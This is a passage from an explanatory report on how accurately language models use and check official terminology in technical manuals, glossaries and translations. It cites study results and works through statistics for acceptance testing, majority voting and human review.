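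None of these studies scored hazard statements separately. For clinical text, the closest measurement is the pharmacists' review of GPT-4's medicine guides. The pharmacists checked for omissions and changes in meaning, not whether the guides used mandated terms.

### Do models know the official definitions?

*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* tested whether models know the standard terms of that field, using 4,618 definitions from an international vocabulary standard. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold gave each model the correct definitions and altered versions, in which software had removed a phrase or swapped key words. The last column is the average of the first two, and random guessing would score 50%.

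| Model | Correct definitions accepted | Altered definitions rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 75% | 63% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no reasoning | 38% | 94% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 33% | 96% | 65% |
| GPT-5 nano, no reasoning | 33% | 90% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no reasoning | 22% | 92% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 16% | 96% | 56% |

Most of the models caught nearly every altered definition because they rejected almost everything. In a glossary of 100 definitions with five errors, GPT-5.2 with reasoning would probably flag all five, along with about 63 correct definitions. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected fewer definitions, but it detected only 48% of the missing phrases, compared with 83% of the swapped words. A sentence with a missing condition still reads well, so the omission is also hard for a person to spot.

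The test may be harsher than it looks, because the printed prompt has a slot for the definition but none for the term, and a definition that has lost a phrase can still be acceptable. The models also had no access to the standard, so the results provide little evidence of how well a model can compare a definition with an official text it has been given, which is the safer way to use a model.

Models also tend to define official terms in their own consistent wording. Heiman (2025), in *The Accuracy, Robustness, and Readability of LLM-Generated Sustainability-Related Word Definitions*, had three small models define 300 terms from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change glossary. The models' definitions averaged 0.57 to 0.59 against the official ones on a measure of similarity in meaning, where identical texts score 1. Repeated definitions from the same model scored 0.96 to 1.00 against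 each other.

A definition with a low similarity score can still be correct in another field. GPT-4o mini sometimes defined "projection" as a psychological defence mechanism because the prompts gave no context. But telling Llama 3.1 8B to follow the IPCC glossary raised its similarity score only from 0.57 to 0.60. Naming a standard in the prompt is therefore a poor substitute for including the relevant definitions, at least with a small model.

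A model asked for simpler language can remove official terms that appear in the source. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries*, Im and Färber (2026) had GPT-4o mini simplify summaries of computer science papers. Scientists and engineers from other fields found the simplified version easier to understand in 73 of 92 comparisons. Computer scientists then edited 47 of the summaries and restored terms that the model had paraphrased, such as "computational lexicon", which it had changed to "computer-based dictionary".

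The model's unedited summaries scored better than the edited ones on automatic readability formulas. Short words and sentences improve these scores, and the formulas can't detect a lost technical term. No outside readers compared the two versions, so the study can't show which served readers better. Replacing "computational lexicon" with "computer-based dictionary" may improve a popular summary, but it is an error in a manual that prescribes the original term.

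### Errors with different consequences

A compliance rate counts all errors equally, but some are far more dangerous than others. Suppose the example pump also has a discharge valve on its outlet, and the mechanic must still close and lock the isolation valve before opening the casing.

| Error | Text | Likely result | Does a word checker catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless synonym | "Close the shut-off valve." | The mechanic closes the right valve, perhaps after some hesitation | Yes, because the name is on the banned list |
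| Name of another part | "Close the discharge valve." | The supply line stays open when the mechanic opens the casing | No, because the name is approved |
| Defined word in its ordinary sense | "Isolate the pump" followed only by "Close the isolation valve." | A colleague can reopen the unlocked valve | No, because every word is approved |

The checker catches only the least dangerous of these three errors, so a manual that passes could be more dangerous than one that fails. Boeing, which sells an STE checker, says no checker can guarantee full compliance, because the standard's goal is clarity, which requires a human writer's judgment.

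How serious an error is also depends on the equipment. "Shut-off valve" is harmless if the mechanic can see only one valve that fits the description. But if a steam line beside the pump has a valve labeled "SHUT-OFF", the mechanic could go to that one instead. Someone who knows the equipment therefore has to decide which errors are serious.

If a manual gives a part number beside each part name, software can check that the name and number belong together and that each step has the same number as the source. This would catch "discharge valve" in a step about the isolation valve, but not a number that was already wrong in the source, as happened at Saab, or a missing instruction to lock the valve.

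### An acceptance test

Before relying on a model, a company can test the documents that its whole process produces, including any checks and corrections. The share of correct terms is a poor guide to how many documents will be free of terminology errors, because each term is another chance for an error. If 99.4% of terms are correct and errors are independent, only about 55% of documents with 100 terms will have no errors.

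Suppose inspectors examine n documents and find no faults. If p is the true share of faulty documents, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If 300 documents are checked and none has a fault, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all its documents are faulty. For documents with 100 terms each, that corresponds to at least 99.99% accuracy per term. If one of the 300 has a fault, the upper bound on faulty documents rises to about 1.6%.

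A process has to be much better than 1% to pass this test dependably.

| True share of faulty documents | Chance that all 300 are clean |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.03% | 91% |

The calculation assumes that the inspectors notice every fault. In the study of medicine guides, the pharmacists each flagged, on average, only 60% of the subsections in which at least one of them found an omission. If inspectors notice 60% of faulty documents, the upper bound becomes 3 / (0.6 × n), or about 1.7% for 300 documents. The company then needs 500 documents to show a rate below 1%. It can estimate its inspectors' detection rate by planting known errors, as Wang and colleagues did.

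The test documents also have to represent the company's real work. A company that generates the same pump procedure 300 times learns little about procedures for other equipment. A new model version or a change to the prompt can alter the error rate, so the company should repeat the test after either change. If it changes the process to fix a fault, it should test the new process on fresh documents, because the old ones have already influenced the design.

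For the most serious errors, a limit of 1% may be far too high. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 documents without such an error, which is more than many companies produce. Rules that software can enforce with certainty are valuable because they don't depend on a sample.

#### Retries and voting

It is tempting to lower the error rate by having a model answer several times and taking the majority answer. Suppose a model gets 10% of its terms wrong. If the errors are random, at least two of three answers will be wrong with probability

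3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

But if the model always gets the same tenth of the terms wrong, all three answers agree and the error rate stays at 10%. Real models are somewhere in between. In Wu and Xiao's study of missing definitions, a majority vote left 62% of the errors in place. Using different models doesn't fully solve the problem either, since all six setups in the software study accepted the same 69 altered definitions.

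Voting can do harm if it makes a wrong answer look well supported. Retries are more useful when an independent check, such as a search for a banned word, can recognise the error. No such search can detect "isolate" used in the wrong sense, so the company wouldn't know which answers to retry.

### With and without human review

The best argument for using models under supervision is that people make terminology errors too. Human reviewers missed 17% of the errors planted in the Chinese standards. Saab's writers found inconsistencies in published manuals, such as "Do a leak check" in one place and "Do a check for leaks" in another, although these weren't very common. In the 2026 translation tests, five of the eight best systems used the required Polish terms more often than the human reference translation did.

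None of these figures gives an error rate per term for human-written manuals, so they cannot show whether a model's draft that has gone through software checks contains more errors than a person's. A company can find out by including some human-written documents in its acceptance test without telling the inspectors which ones they are.

Models may also be useful as second reviewers. The agents built on GPT-5.5 missed 27% of the planted errors in the Chinese standards, and people missed 17%. If agents and people missed errors independently, a review by both would miss under 5%. If the agents missed everything that people missed, they would add only false alarms. Wang and colleagues did not test people and agents together.

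The case against using models unsupervised is that software can remove listed words but can't tell whether a step names the wrong valve or leaves out the lock, and models are unreliable at finding such errors themselves. Good wording may also make people less careful. Ghazanfari and colleagues point out that listeners use fluency to decide how closely to check what they hear, and a model can sound like a controller while giving the wrong instruction.

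A human reviewer who knows the equipment therefore needs to compare each step with the source, including its warnings and definitions, rather than read only the finished text. With that review and software checks for listed words, a model can reasonably be used to draft or pre-check a manual. No test on regulated documents comes close to showing that the reviewer is unnecessary.
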